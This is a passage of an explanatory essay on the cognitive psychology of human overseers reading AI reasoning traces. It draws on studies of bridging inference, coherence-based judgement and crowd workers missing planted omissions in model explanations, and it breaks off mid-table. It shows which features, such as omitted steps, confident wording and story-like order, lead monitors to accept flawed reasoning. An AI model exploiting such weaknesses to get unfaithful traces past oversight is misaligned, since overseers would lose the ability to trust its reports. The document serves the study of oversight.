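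## Which missing links readers fill in, and when

Readers often have to supply an unstated link to take two neighbouring sentences as cause and effect. Psychologists call any link that a reader supplies between a sentence and earlier text a bridging inference. *The role of working memory capacity and knowledge access in text inference* (Singer and Ritchot, 1996) gives the example of a spy who throws his report into a fire, after which ashes float up the chimney. The reader concludes that the first event caused the second, and may also infer that the report burned, that it was made of paper, and that paper burns to ash.

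Readers can also make inferences that aren't needed to connect sentences, which Singer calls elaborative inferences. For example, a reader of "Valerie left early for the birthday party" could reasonably suppose that she was bringing a present. If the text then says that Valerie spent an hour shopping at the mall, the present becomes a bridge between the two sentences, because it explains why she left early.

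### Supplying a premise and checking it

According to Singer's validation model, readers check an inferred link between sentences before they accept it. Suppose they read "Dorothy poured the bucket of water on the bonfire. The bonfire went out." They first derive a fact that would make the link hold, in this case that water extinguishes fire. They then compare this fact with what they know, and accept the link if the two agree.

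Singer and colleagues tested the model by asking people "Does water extinguish fire?" after they had read the two sentences. Other participants read that Dorothy placed the bucket by the bonfire, which gives a sequence of events but no obvious cause. People answered faster after the version with the pouring, as they should if they had just retrieved the fact. Singer and Ritchot consider three other explanations for this difference. The word "poured" might have brought the fact to mind by itself, but the difference disappeared when people read only the first sentence. People might still have been processing the sentences when they reached the question, but the difference remained when the question came at the end of a short story. Finally, people might have compared the question with the text only when they had to answer it, but a later experiment found that the outcome sentence brought the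 fact to mind more strongly after the causal version.

*Causal Bridging Inferences* (Singer, 1993) extended the test to sequences whose outcome conflicts with what people know about water and fire. *Comprehending consistent and inconsistent causal text sequences* (Singer, 1996) reports that people again answered faster than after a plain sequence of events. Readers apparently retrieve the relevant fact even when it counts against the causal link.

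However, readers check the missing link against a general fact. Knowing that water extinguishes fire makes it plausible that Dorothy's water put out this fire, but it doesn't rule out that the rain did. The same limit applies to the invented trace about eggs, in which "So 21 eggs are left" follows "Broken eggs cannot be sold." A reader might connect the two by supposing that eggs a farmer can't sell don't count as left. That is plausible enough to pass the check, although the subtraction never uses it. In the triangle trace that Barez and colleagues describe, a length changes from 16 to 13 without comment. A reader can explain the change by supposing that the model noticed its mistake, which also passes the check because people often correct themselves silently.

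Bridging is harder when the sentences to be linked are further apart. In an earlier experiment by Singer's group, readers had to work out that the spy's report had burned. Readers with a larger working memory and readers who were better at retrieving relevant knowledge did this more accurately, but only when two other sentences separated the mention of the fire from the mention of the ashes. Overseers who read long traces may therefore differ most in the links they make between distant steps.

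### What readers infer without trying

A text allows far more inferences than anyone could make while reading it, and in the early 1990s psychologists disagreed about which ones readers routinely make. McKoon and Ratcliff proposed in their minimalist hypothesis (1992) that readers automatically make only the inferences that rest on easily available information or that they need to make neighbouring statements cohere. Readers make others only when they have a special purpose. Graesser, Singer and Trabasso replied in *Constructing inferences during narrative text comprehension* (1994) with a constructionist theory, in which readers search after meaning. They try to serve their own goals, to make the text cohere both from one sentence to the next and as a whole, and to explain why it mentions each action and event.

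*Discourse Comprehension* (Graesser, Millis and Zwaan, 1997) compares the two theories using a fragment of a fairy tale in which a dragon drags off a girl and a hero comes and fights it. The table shows which inferences each theory predicts someone reading with no special purpose will make.

| Possible inference | Minimalist hypothesis | Search after meaning |
|---|---|---|
| The girl was frightened (a cause) | Perhaps | Yes |
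| The hero wanted to rescue her (a goal) | No | Yes |
| The hero threw a spear (a means) | No | No |
| The hero married the girl (a consequence) | No | No |
| The dragon has scales (a property) | No | No |

The theories differ most clearly over goals. Graesser and colleagues cite experiments in which people read a story and then responded to a test word that named a possible inference. A fast response suggests the reader had already made that inference. Responses indicated that readers inferred main goals much more than the means of achieving them, which favours the constructionist theory. But *Superordinate Goal Inferences* points out that there was a long delay between the sentence and the test word, so the inference may not have been automatic.

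Evidence about causes fits both theories better. *The Time Course of Generating Causal Antecedent and Causal Consequence Inferences* (1993) reports that readers inferred the causes of events once they had at least 400 milliseconds, but did not infer consequences. Readers seem to look for an explanation more readily than they predict what comes next, and in a trace they would look for it in the earlier steps.

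The best evidence against minimalism is that readers connect distant parts of a text. If a story describes a character as a vegetarian and much later has her eat a hamburger, people slow down at the hamburger, even when the sentences around it fit together. Readers who connected only neighbouring sentences would be unlikely to slow down there. Singer and colleagues (1994), in *Minimal or Global Inference During Reading*, cite findings of this kind and add that minimalism is hard to falsify, because a defender can always say that the information behind an unexpected inference was easily available.

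McKoon's own experiments show that readers can leave a pronoun unresolved. In McKoon (1991), in *Reading*, participants read short texts about a man and a woman that ended with an unambiguous "he" or "she". Each word appeared for 250 milliseconds, roughly a student's normal reading pace. If readers had worked out whom the pronoun meant, they should have recognised that person's name faster afterwards, but they did not. They did so only when the words came much more slowly and the texts were short enough for them to predict the pronoun and the test. At the normal pace, readers did connect a phrase such as "the criminal" to a burglar mentioned earlier, so the pace had not prevented all connections. These experiments are about pronouns rather than causes, but they suggest that slow, predictable tests can elicit inferences that people would not otherwise make.

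Later accounts moved the two sides closer together. In the memory-based account, whatever a reader has in mind activates earlier text and general knowledge in proportion to how well they match it, a process called resonance. Reading about the hamburger can remind the reader of the vegetarian from many pages earlier without any deliberate search, so distant information can be "easily available" too. *Causal Inferences and World Knowledge*, by Noordman, Vonk and colleagues, adopts this account and adds that a reader's goals also affect what comes to mind.

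Graesser and colleagues favour the constructionist theory, but they think minimalism is probably right when people read very quickly, know little about the subject, and have a text that lacks overall coherence. An overseer skimming a long trace on an unfamiliar technical problem may nearly meet all three conditions.

### Explanations of unfamiliar subjects

Most of this evidence comes from stories about familiar events. A reasoning trace is usually closer to expository text, which explains a subject, and readers of such text may lack the knowledge they need to infer a missing link. *Minimalism versus constructionism* argues that readers without that knowledge do not connect neighbouring sentences at all.

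Noordman and colleagues tested this with texts on subjects such as spray cans. One text explained that chlorine compounds work well as propellants "because they react with almost no other substance". This reason supports the conclusion only if a propellant must not react with the product in the can. Half the texts stated the needed premise in an earlier sentence. If readers normally work out the premise themselves, they should take longer to read the "because" sentence when the text leaves it out.

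The table gives average reading times in milliseconds from this and related experiments. The last two rows cover only the "because" clause, and the texts varied, so times can be compared only within a row.

| Readers and task | Premise stated | Premise left out | Reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reading, unfamiliar subject | 3,807 | 3,921 | No |
| Reading to answer a question about the causal relation | 4,700 | 5,411 | Yes |
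| Reading to answer a question about something else | 4,243 | 4,014 | No |
| Checking each sentence for consistency | 5,478 | 6,093 | Yes |
| Economics texts, non-experts | 3,734 | 3,845 | No |
| Economics texts, experts | 3,027 | 3,449 | Yes |

In ordinary reading, people took about the same time whether or not the text had stated the premise. They seem to have worked it out only afterwards, when they responded to a test statement about it. Those responses took 2,955 milliseconds if the text had left the premise out and 2,657 if it had stated it.

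An experiment like this could miss a small difference, but another result supports the same conclusion. Noordman and colleagues replaced the stated premise with its opposite, so that the text said propellants must combine with the product. When they asked participants to check the texts for possible improvements, 76 per cent missed the contradiction. When they warned participants that there might be an inconsistency, 45 per cent still missed it. These readers had seen "because" and read on without working out what premise the reason depended on.

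The economics texts separate knowledge of a subject's vocabulary from knowledge of its causal relations. The experts were advanced doctoral students in economics, and the others were doctoral students in fields such as psychology and linguistics. Both groups were equally familiar with terms such as "inflation" and "exports", but only the experts knew how such factors affect one another. In one sentence, American exports were falling because rising inflation was harming the country's competitive position. Experts read this reason more slowly when the text had not already said that competitive position affects exports, which suggests that they supplied that link themselves. Non-experts took about the same time either way.

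Readers may need a prompt to infer even a familiar causal link. In an eye-tracking experiment, people read that Mr Smith was delayed and that there was a large traffic jam, with or without "because" between the two clauses. They spent 512 milliseconds on the last words with "because" and 448 without it. A second experiment used the same texts and added a test statement about the link. People again read the last words more slowly with "because" (581 milliseconds against 547), but they then took less time to confirm that traffic jams cause delays. This suggests that they had spent the extra reading time making the inference. Reasoning traces contain many words like "so" and "therefore", so their readers usually have such a prompt.

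For logical dependence, these results suggest that overseers will check the unstated premises in subjects they know and take many others on trust. Causal dependence is different, because readers can't infer from their knowledge of the subject what the model would have written without a given step. The arithmetic in Levy and colleagues' narrative test was easy enough for every participant to count as an expert, yet they averaged only 29 per cent. They may have supplied links from their knowledge of how people solve problems, or they may have accepted the order and wording of the trace without adding anything. Their choices alone don't show which.

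### Reading for a purpose

Noordman and colleagues found that readers worked out an unfamiliar premise when they had to answer a question about the causal relation or check every sentence for consistency. A question about another part of the text had no such effect. Extra effort therefore seems to help most when readers focus on the relevant link.

Readers' broader goals also affect which inferences they make. For *The effects of readers' goals on inference generation and memory for texts* (2001), van den Broek and colleagues asked people to think aloud while they read. People reading to study made more inferences that explained earlier events or predicted later ones, while people reading for entertainment made more personal associations and evaluations and remembered the texts less well. Van den Broek and colleagues propose that a goal changes the reader's standard of coherence, which is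 how well the parts of the text must connect before the reader is satisfied. The memory benefit of reading to study is less certain, because Narvaez, van den Broek and Ruiz (1999) found in *The Influence of Reading Purpose on Inference Generation and Comprehension in Reading* that purpose made no difference to performance measured after reading.

An overseer presumably reads more like a student than like someone reading for fun, and so is likely to supply more explanations. A careful reader of an economics text can check those explanations against knowledge of economics, but careful reading of a trace may only add more untested links. In the narrative test, taking longer over a question did not make participants more accurate.

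### Missing steps in model explanations

In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025, since revised), Park, Deng and colleagues directly tested whether people notice when a model's explanation lacks a step. They took 400 moral scenarios, each a picture with a short description, from a benchmark that labels the conduct shown as acceptable or unacceptable. For each scenario, OpenAI's GPT-4V wrote two step-by-step explanations, one reaching the benchmark's verdict and the other the opposite. Two people checked that the explanations were free of errors.

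The researchers left some explanations free of errors and put one error into each of the others. For an omission, they removed a sentence that the verdict relied on and edited the surrounding text to hide the gap. For a contradiction, they rewrote such a sentence to deny its main claim. For a hallucination, they added a plausible detail that appeared in neither the picture nor the description. They also varied the tone by adding hedges such as "perhaps" or confident phrases such as "without doubt".

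Each of 800 American crowd workers read one explanation. They first said whether the reasoning contained "a factual or logical error", then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the verdict and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgments.

| Explanation | Reported an error | When the verdict matched the benchmark | When it did not | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
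| Clean | 15.5% | 4% | 27% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 31% | 48% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 55% | 82% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Hallucination | 66.3% | 51% | 78% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Readers reported errors in 15.5 per cent of clean explanations. A missing step raised that rate by about 24 percentage points, compared with 51 for a hallucination and 54 for a contradiction. Some readers who flagged an explanation with a missing step may have objected to something else in it.

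Readers flagged 4 per cent of clean explanations that reached the benchmark's verdict and 27 per cent of those that reached the opposite one. Park and colleagues suggest that some readers treated a conclusion they disliked as evidence of bad reasoning. That is likely, but arguments for the less popular verdict may also be weaker in ways that the checkers did not count as errors.

Trust correlated closely with agreement (0.82). On clean explanations, trust averaged 4.45 when the verdict matched the benchmark and 1.97 when it didn't, a much larger gap than any of the planted errors produced. This is partly reasonable, because readers were asked about trusting the system's judgments, and a verdict that seems wrong is a good reason not to. The worry for oversight is that readers may overlook bad reasoning when they agree with the verdict. When the verdict matched the benchmark, 45 per cent of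 readers reported no error even though the explanation contained a contradiction.

People who missed an error gave the flawed explanations average ratings of 4.08 for agreement and 3.12 for trust, about the same as for error-free ones. Those who reported an error gave them 3.30 and 1.99. These comparisons can't show whether noticing an error lowered trust or whether distrustful people looked harder for errors. Park and colleagues do not claim that agreement made people less attentive.

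When the error was an omission, 27.5 per cent of readers missed it and still rated their agreement or trust at 5 or higher, compared with 14.5 per cent for contradictions and 13.0 per cent for hallucinations. A separate breakdown in the paper gives 42 per cent for omissions with matching verdicts and 35 per cent for other omissions, which can't average to 27.5. Omissions have the highest rate in both sets of figures, but their exact rate is uncertain.

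Confident wording reduced reports of errors. Readers reported an error in 50.4 per cent of hedged explanations, 47.0 per cent of neutral ones and 40.5 per cent of confident ones, while agreement and trust hardly changed. These rates average 46 per cent, which is close to the average of about 48 per cent across all four kinds of explanation and well below the 58 per cent across the three flawed kinds, so they must include reports about clean explanations. Confident wording may therefore have made people less willing to report any error, real or imagined, as well as worse at finding real ones. Park and colleagues report that the effect was strongest for omissions.

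### Filling a gap or failing to see it

Readers may have supplied the missing step themselves, which could explain the omission result. Park and colleagues raise this possibility, noting that people may have considered some missing steps too obvious to mention. This explanation fits the validation model and is plausible for everyday moral situations, because most people already know the premises. For example, someone who reads that a man took a stranger's umbrella and that this was wrong hardly needs to be told that stealing is wrong.

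Park and colleagues also give a simpler explanation. A reader can detect a contradiction or an invented detail by comparing it with another sentence or with the picture, but to notice an omission, the reader has to know what should be there. A reader could therefore miss an omission without having filled it in, much as Noordman's readers passed over the premise about propellants.

The wording of the question may also matter, because some people would not call a missing step "a factual or logical error", even though it makes an argument incomplete. Tests with AI models as checkers suggest how large this effect could be. Given the same question as the human readers, a model found 31 per cent of omissions, 75 per cent of contradictions and 82 per cent of hallucinations. When the researchers added definitions of the three errors, it found 79 per cent of omissions, while its false alarms on clean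 explanations stayed at 20 per cent. When they told it to look for missing premises, it found 90 per cent of omissions but also flagged half of the clean explanations.

So the material contained enough information to detect most of the omissions, at least for a model that knew what counted as one. Human readers might also detect more of them if given the definitions, which Park and colleagues did not provide. The model's improvement doesn't decide between the other two explanations, because a definition could prompt a checker either to look for an absence or to stop excusing one. Six models, like the people, found omissions hardest to detect, but this doesn't decide between the explanations either, because models learn from human writing, which often leaves out obvious premises, and may fill gaps as people do.

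Omissions raised the rate of reported errors by 27 points when the verdict matched the benchmark and by 21 when it didn't. These results show no sign that readers fill gaps out of sympathy with the conclusion, which should have made the increase smaller when the verdict suited them. The test is weak, though, and with only about 100 readers in each group, the difference could easily be chance.

Poor visibility and an unclear question can together explain the omission result even if no readers filled gaps, although some probably did. Singer's bonfire method could show how many did. A researcher would remove a premise from an explanation, then time people's answers to a question about that premise. Only readers who had supplied the premise should answer faster than readers of a control text that didn't call for it.

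The balance may well differ in technical traces. A reader who knows the field can supply a missing premise without noticing the gap, while a newcomer may not realise the argument needs one. Both would report that nothing was missing, but the newcomer would be more likely to accept a step that no valid premise supports.

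## When a coherent account is taken for a correct one

Readers can check a missing link against what they know, but they also judge an account as a whole. A claim that looks doubtful by itself can seem sound because it fits the surrounding claims and their conclusion. Psychologists call this coherence-based reasoning. As people draw a conclusion from the evidence, they also reassess the evidence in light of that conclusion, adjusting their belief in each until the two fit.

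### A network that settles

In *Coherence as Constraint Satisfaction*, Thagard and Verbeurgt (1997) define coherence formally. Propositions are nodes in a network, joined by weighted links that are positive if two propositions fit together and negative if they conflict. A reader satisfies a positive link by accepting both propositions or rejecting both, and a negative link by accepting one and rejecting the other. The most coherent view is the one whose satisfied links have the greatest total weight.

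Nobody could find that view by trying every combination, because 100 propositions allow more than 10³⁰ of them. One practical method gives each node an activation between −1 (firm rejection) and 1 (firm acceptance) and updates all the nodes together until the values stop changing. The input to node j is the sum of its neighbours' activations, each multiplied by the weight of the link:

net(j) = Σ w(i,j) × a(i)

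The new activation is then

a(j) × (1 − d) + net(j) × (1 − a(j)) if the input is positive

a(j) × (1 − d) + net(j) × (a(j) + 1) otherwise

Here d is a small decay, say 0.05, that pulls every belief back towards zero. The second term pushes the belief towards 1 or −1, and pushes less as the belief nears that limit. The network isn't guaranteed to settle or find the best solution, but in practice it usually does well.

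In an invented case, a reader considers three propositions. The conclusion is that Ben took a bicycle. A camera filmed him at the rack, which is strong evidence, and a neighbour says she heard his voice there, which the reader slightly doubts. The reader's prior knowledge acts as a fixed outside input of 0.10 to the camera evidence and −0.01 to the neighbour's claim. Considered separately, the two propositions settle at 0.67 and −0.17. The reader then connects each to the conclusion with a positive link of 0.10.

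| | Before linking | After 10 updates | After 20 updates | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben took the bicycle | 0 | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| The camera filmed Ben | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| The neighbour heard Ben | −0.17 | −0.01 | 0.25 | 0.56 |

In the first update, the conclusion receives 0.10 × 0.67 − 0.10 × 0.17 = 0.05 and rises from 0 to 0.05. It then starts to support the neighbour's claim. By the fourth update that support outweighs the reader's doubt, and by the eleventh the reader believes her, although no new information about her has come in. Her initially doubted claim also makes the reader more certain of the conclusion, which would settle at only 0.60 without it.

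### Evidence that shifts toward the verdict

In *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction*, Holyoak and Simon (1999) looked for the same pattern in people by having students act as judges in a fictional libel case. A software company called Quest went bankrupt after an investor, Jack Smith, posted a negative message about it online, and Quest sued him. The two sides disagreed on six points, including whether the message was true, why Smith posted it, and whether the Internet is more like a newspaper, which libel law covers, or a telephone system, which it doesn't.

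Students first rated claims similar to the parties' arguments, one at a time, from −5 to 5, in short scenarios that didn't mention the case. They then read the case, gave a verdict and rated the claims again as the parties' arguments. The main analysis covers 48 students, of whom 26 decided for Quest and 22 for Smith. On a combined score where positive numbers favour Quest, students who later sided with Quest initially averaged 0.37, and those who later sided with Smith averaged −0.20. After both groups had read the same arguments and given their verdicts, their averages had moved in opposite directions, to 1.42 and −1.56.

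Beforehand, both groups mildly agreed that the Internet resembled a newspaper and that it resembled a telephone system. Afterwards, each group favoured the comparison that suited its verdict and rejected the other. Three quarters of the students chose one of the top two levels of confidence, although they had split almost evenly on the verdict.

People might decide first and then adjust their reasons to fit. To test this, Holyoak and Simon told 30 of the students to wait for another judge's ruling before deciding, and had them rate the arguments in the meantime. Nearly all of the shift had already happened by then, which Holyoak and Simon take as evidence that growing coherence helps to produce the decision. But these students had just said which way they were leaning, so some may have already decided privately. The main analysis also excludes six of them who later changed sides. *The Redux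 of Cognitive Consistency Theories*, a later study that used a legal case, found that participants who changed their preferred decision changed their view of the facts to match.

Another experiment gave 64 students different accounts of Smith's past. When he had a record of unscrupulous manipulation, 78 per cent decided for Quest, compared with 28 per cent when he had a record of honest criticism. His record also affected whether students thought the message was true and whether they thought it had caused the bankruptcy. Their views on regulating online speech and on the newspaper comparison shifted in the same direction, but those shifts could be due to chance.

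Some of this spread is reasonable, since a dishonest man's message is less likely to be true. Holyoak and Simon compared two kinds of statistical model. In the direct models, Smith's record affected several judgments directly. In the coherence model, it directly affected only the judgment of his motive, which affected the verdict, which in turn affected all the other judgments. On an index where 1 is a perfect fit, the best direct model scored 0.85 and the coherence model scored 0.90, or 0.98 with an added link between two closely related judgments. These results favour the coherence model but don't rule out a direct effect.

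The students also misremembered their first ratings. About half an hour after giving them, those who had decided for Smith recalled an average of −0.81, when the true figure was −0.34. People who remember their old opinions as close to their new ones have little reason to suspect that the verdict changed their opinions. In *A Third View of the Black Box*, Simon (2004) argues that the process inflates support for whichever decision a person chooses, and that courts therefore need procedures to counteract it.

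### The order of the evidence

In Pennington and Hastie's story model (*Explanation-Based Decision Making*, 1987), jurors make evidence cohere by arranging it into a story of events, goals and actions, then choose the verdict that best matches it. They judge a story by whether it is complete, consistent and plausible, and feel more certain when no rival story is as good.

In their earlier studies, Pennington and Hastie found that jurors who chose different verdicts told different stories. Jurors also tended to "recognise" sentences that fitted their own story, even ones that nobody had presented. But jurors could have chosen a verdict first and then made up a story to justify it. Pennington and Hastie therefore varied how easy each side's story was to build while keeping the evidence the same.

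They had 130 college students listen to a 100-sentence summary of a real murder trial, with 50 sentences for each side and the prosecution always first. Each side's evidence came either in story order, which followed the original events, or in witness order, which followed the testimony at the trial. The table gives the percentage who chose "guilty".

| | Defence in story order | Defence in witness order |
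|---|---|---|
| Prosecution in story order | 59% | 78% |
| Prosecution in witness order | 31% | 63% |

Changing only the order moved the conviction rate from 31 to 78 per cent. The individual percentages are rough because each cell had about 30 students, but story order helped each side whichever order the other side used. Students also rated a side's case as stronger when it was in story order. The experiment can't separate the effect of a story being more coherent from the effect of it being easier to follow and remember, and both may have contributed.

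A reasoning trace resembles evidence presented in story order, because it describes the work as one solver's progress from question to answer. An overseer who reads a single trace usually sees no competing account of how the model might have reached the same answer, so the story model predicts high confidence in the account the trace gives.

### An answer the reader already accepts

Suppose a reader works out that 21 eggs are left before reading the invented trace about the farmer. The answer then has strong outside support in the network, so every step with a positive link to it should gain credibility. "Four trays of six eggs make 24 eggs" should gain little because it is already credible. "Broken eggs cannot be sold" should gain the most because it is more doubtful, since a bakery might buy cracked eggs, but seems to explain why three eggs no longer count. "Okay, let me take this slowly"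 gains nothing because it makes no claim that could support 21.

The reader may then conclude that the answer needed the two statements about eggs but not the remark. This prediction goes beyond the evidence, because Holyoak and Simon asked how far people agreed with arguments, not which arguments had produced a decision. But coherence does not prevent the mistake. The links in the network are symmetric, so a step supports the answer exactly as much as the answer supports the step. A settled network therefore shows that two propositions fit together, but not whether the model would have written one without the other.

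Knowing the answer in advance may make readers more biased. The Cultural Cognition Project's *Modeling the incoherence of coherence based reasoning* (2016) describes people as reasonably unbiased until they become confident in one outcome. A reader who starts with the answer has no such unbiased period. If the trace ends in an answer the reader rejects, the same process should make even sound steps look worse.

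The network may also explain why readers in Park and colleagues' study noticed omissions less often than contradictions. A contradiction adds a negative link, which lowers the coherence of the whole account, whereas an omission only removes a positive link, and the remaining steps can still fit together.

### Agreement with displayed reasoning

People who read an AI's reasoning become somewhat more willing to follow it, even when they have information the model lacks. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) had 752 online participants act as hiring managers. A formula determined the correct decisions from each candidate's education, experience and personality fit, giving personality fit the most weight. Participants and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro worked from the same ten past decisions. For each new candidate, participants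 decided alone, saw the AI's recommendation and then made a final decision. They earned 7.5 cents for every correct decision.

For the first 20 candidates, neither the participants nor the AI knew the personality rating. For the next 20, participants saw the rating, and the researchers told them that the AI did not. One group saw only a message that the AI was thinking, followed by its recommendation. Another also saw one line of reasoning, and the last group saw three lines of reasoning that all reached the same recommendation.

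| | No reasoning | Brief | Extensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with the AI, participant knows more | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy from the extra information | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

When participants knew more than the AI, seeing its reasoning raised their agreement with it by about four percentage points. That is less than one extra agreement per person over 20 candidates, but it went in the wrong direction, and participants gained less from what only they knew. Chen and colleagues conclude that displayed reasoning crowds out human knowledge. But the gain may be smaller partly because the groups that saw the reasoning had less room to improve. The baseline was the first 20 candidates, when following the AI was a good policy and seeing its reasoning had modestly improved accuracy.

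Coherence could explain the rise in agreement, but the study doesn't test this, because participants never rated individual steps. Agreement was practically the same whether participants saw one line of reasoning or three that agreed, which fits that explanation poorly, because three should support a recommendation more than one does. Participants may have needed only one adequate reason, or seeing any reasoning may have made the AI seem careful. They also read streamlined versions of Gemini's reasoning, which were probably tidier than an ordinary trace.

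### Preference and performance

Lim and colleagues found that people don't always check solutions best in the format they prefer. The 50 participants, recruited in university classes, saw six formats. Every solution originally reached the right answer, and the researchers then planted errors in some of them. The table gives the share of participants who preferred each format overall, their agreement on the key step (Krippendorff's alpha), how often they reported an error in a correct solution, and how often they located a planted error.

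| Format | Preferred | Key-step agreement | False alarms | Errors located |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 0.34 | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Plain step-by-step text | 22% | 0.30 | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Majority choice from five traces | 0% | 0.37 | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| Plan, then solution | 26% | 0.26 | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Ordered subproblems | 22% | 0.19 | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| General template, then solution | 14% | 0.11 | 17.4% | 52.2% |

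The plan format was the most popular, and participants most often chose it as the format that best showed how steps depend on each other, but they located far fewer errors in it than in plain text. With a plan, they agreed more about which step gave important support (0.30, against 0.07 for plain text), but no more about the key step. A visible plan may make a solution feel well organised without making it easier to check.

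The subproblem format is a less clear case. More participants picked it than any other format as the best for locating errors and for critical evaluation. It had the most false alarms, but participants also located 90.5 per cent of its errors, so their opinion of it was partly right.

These percentages come from few judgments, because each participant checked each format only once and some solutions were correct while others were faulty. The figures for plain text would fit 21 errors located out of 22 and 2 false alarms out of 26, while 20.8 per cent would fit 5 false alarms out of 24. That difference in false alarms could easily be chance. The test also differed slightly between formats, because only the subproblem and template formats had planted errors in the factual questions. Plain text's advantage over the plan format in locating errors is large enough to take more seriously.

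Participants rated plain text highest for both ease of understanding (4.12 out of 5) and willingness to rely on it (4.04). Plain text was also the format they checked best, so they were not simply drawn to structure.

### When coherence is good evidence

When claims fit together, that is often a good sign that they are true. If the camera convinces a reader that Ben took the bicycle, the voice is more likely to have been his, and the reader is right to give the neighbour more credit. *Probabilistic Networks and Explanatory Coherence* argues that ECHO, Thagard's computer model of how people weigh explanations, can serve as an efficient approximation to probabilistic reasoning. The approximation fails in the bicycle example when the neighbour's increased credibility counts as further evidence against Ben. A probabilistic calculation would use her report only once, at its original strength.

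Thagard and Verbeurgt accept that coherence alone doesn't establish truth, since false beliefs can also fit together. They therefore give priority to the results of observation and experiment, so that a hypothesis has to fit something outside itself. Readers can similarly check a mathematics trace against the numbers in the question and the rules of arithmetic. They can multiply four by six without trusting the trace. A planted error will usually conflict with the given numbers or the rules, which helps explain how participants found nearly all such errors in plain text. But the text gives readers nothing similar for checking a claim about what the model relied on, so they can only compare the trace with itself.

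### Checking a solution and attributing its cause

An overseer can check whether a solution's answer follows from the question by sound steps, or investigate which steps affected what the model wrote. The results of these two checks vary independently, as four cases from earlier experiments illustrate.

| | It changed what the model wrote later | No sign of an effect |
|---|---|---|
| Sound step | The subtraction that left 16 dance students | The restatement of the numbers in the sprint problem |
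| Faulty step | The substituted reasoning about which files were locked | The triangle side given as 16 |

The triangle case is less certain than the others because nobody removed the wrong length, but the model evidently didn't use it in its later sum. Even a reader who correctly sorted these four steps into sound and faulty would not know which ones had affected the answer.

An overseer's task depends on its purpose. Someone who only needs to know how many eggs are left can just check the arithmetic, and a clear, coherent trace makes that easier. Suppose instead that a question comes with a correct hint from a professor, and the model gives the hinted answer with a valid derivation. An overseer can confirm every step and correctly accept the answer. But to find out whether the model would have given that answer without the hint, someone has to remove the hint and run the model again.

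## Reading a trace as the record of someone thinking

Asking why a model gave a hinted answer sounds like asking about a person, and the wording of most traces adds to that impression. Most are written in the first person and contain statements of goals and words such as "hmm" and "wait". A reader who takes a trace as the record of someone thinking can also connect its steps by their purpose. If the thinker wanted to find James's weekly total, the reader can treat every step as something the thinker did to find it, even where no "so" or "because" joins the steps.

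### Goals, shapes and labels

Story readers connect actions through goals. *Inferences during Reading* (Suh and Trabasso, 1993) used stories such as one about Betty, a girl who wants to give her mother a present. In one version she buys a purse, and in the other everything is too expensive. In both, she later knits a sweater. Readers tended to connect the knitting with the present only when Betty still had nothing to give.

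The question at the start of a trace resembles Betty's missing present because it stays unresolved until the final answer. A reader can connect every step to the wish to answer that question, so the connection doesn't help distinguish one step from another.

People need very little prompting to see goals. In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944), Heider and Simmel showed 34 students a short silent film in which two triangles and a circle move around a rectangle with a flap that opens, then asked them to write down what happened. Only one described the film in purely geometric terms. Nearly all the others described living beings, usually people, who chased, fought and hid. The students knew they were watching shapes, so people can describe something as having aims without believing that it does. An overseer may likewise write "the model wanted to check its work" as shorthand,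 but this risks implying that the wish produced the check.

A trace gives readers far more material than a triangle does, because it uses the language people use about their own minds. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist interviewed in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), thinks people naturally see a human behind language. The essay also cites a 1976 warning by the computer scientist Drew McDermott that a researcher who names a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" may come to believe that it understands. McDermott recommended calling the loop "G0034" until somebody has shown that it does.

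Labels can change how people read a text. In *Effect of Genre Expectations on Text Comprehension* (1994), Zwaan gave people identical texts and told some that they were news stories and others that they were literature. Those who expected literature read more slowly and remembered the exact wording better, but remembered the situation less well than those who expected news. The labels "thinking" and "reasoning" may similarly lead readers to expect a mind at work. Researchers could test this directly with Zwaan's method by presenting the same trace to one group as a model's thoughts and to another as intermediate program output, then comparing the links each group draws between its steps.

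### The case against a thinker

*Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025) argues that labels such as "reasoning" and "thinking" do harm. One example is the "aha" that DeepSeek highlighted in traces from its R1 model. A person who says "aha" has usually just changed their mind. Kambhampati and colleagues argue that the model has no lasting internal state to change, and that its next round of computation differs from the last only because the text is one token longer.

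That describes the writing cycle correctly, as the state account does, but it doesn't settle what "aha" indicates, because a longer text can lead to quite different results. Experiments are needed to find out whether those results shift around an "aha".

Kambhampati and colleagues' point about where the human style comes from is harder to dismiss. An early version of R1, trained only by reinforcement learning, mixed English and Chinese in its traces. DeepSeek then trained the model further on curated English examples, and by their account its accuracy fell. The released model's tidy English is therefore partly a choice DeepSeek made for readers. Kambhampati and colleagues accept that some passages may still correspond to reasoning, but they consider any such match accidental and unsafe to rely on.

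They also describe two of their own group's studies of human readers. In one, people who couldn't check an answer themselves trusted it more when they saw a trace or a summary of one, whether or not the answer was right. A trace can therefore raise readers' trust without helping them tell good answers from bad ones. In the other study, R1's long traces were the most useful for training smaller models, but people rated them the least interpretable.

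### Traces from the wrong problem

The same group's best-known experiment, in *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025), tests whether a trace has to be about the problem being solved. The researchers trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Some models learned from the solutions alone. Others also learned to write a record of how A*, a standard search algorithm, explored the maze. For a third set of models, the researchers swapped these records between problems, so that each maze came with its correct solution and the search record from an unrelated maze.

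In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) tried the same swap with artificial school mathematics problems. Kambhampati is an author of both papers. The table shows the share of new problems the models solved.

| Traces used in training | Mazes | Maths, all trained lengths | Maths, longest trained length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 87.6% | 24.7% |
| From the same problem | 79.9% | 100.0% | 98.8% |
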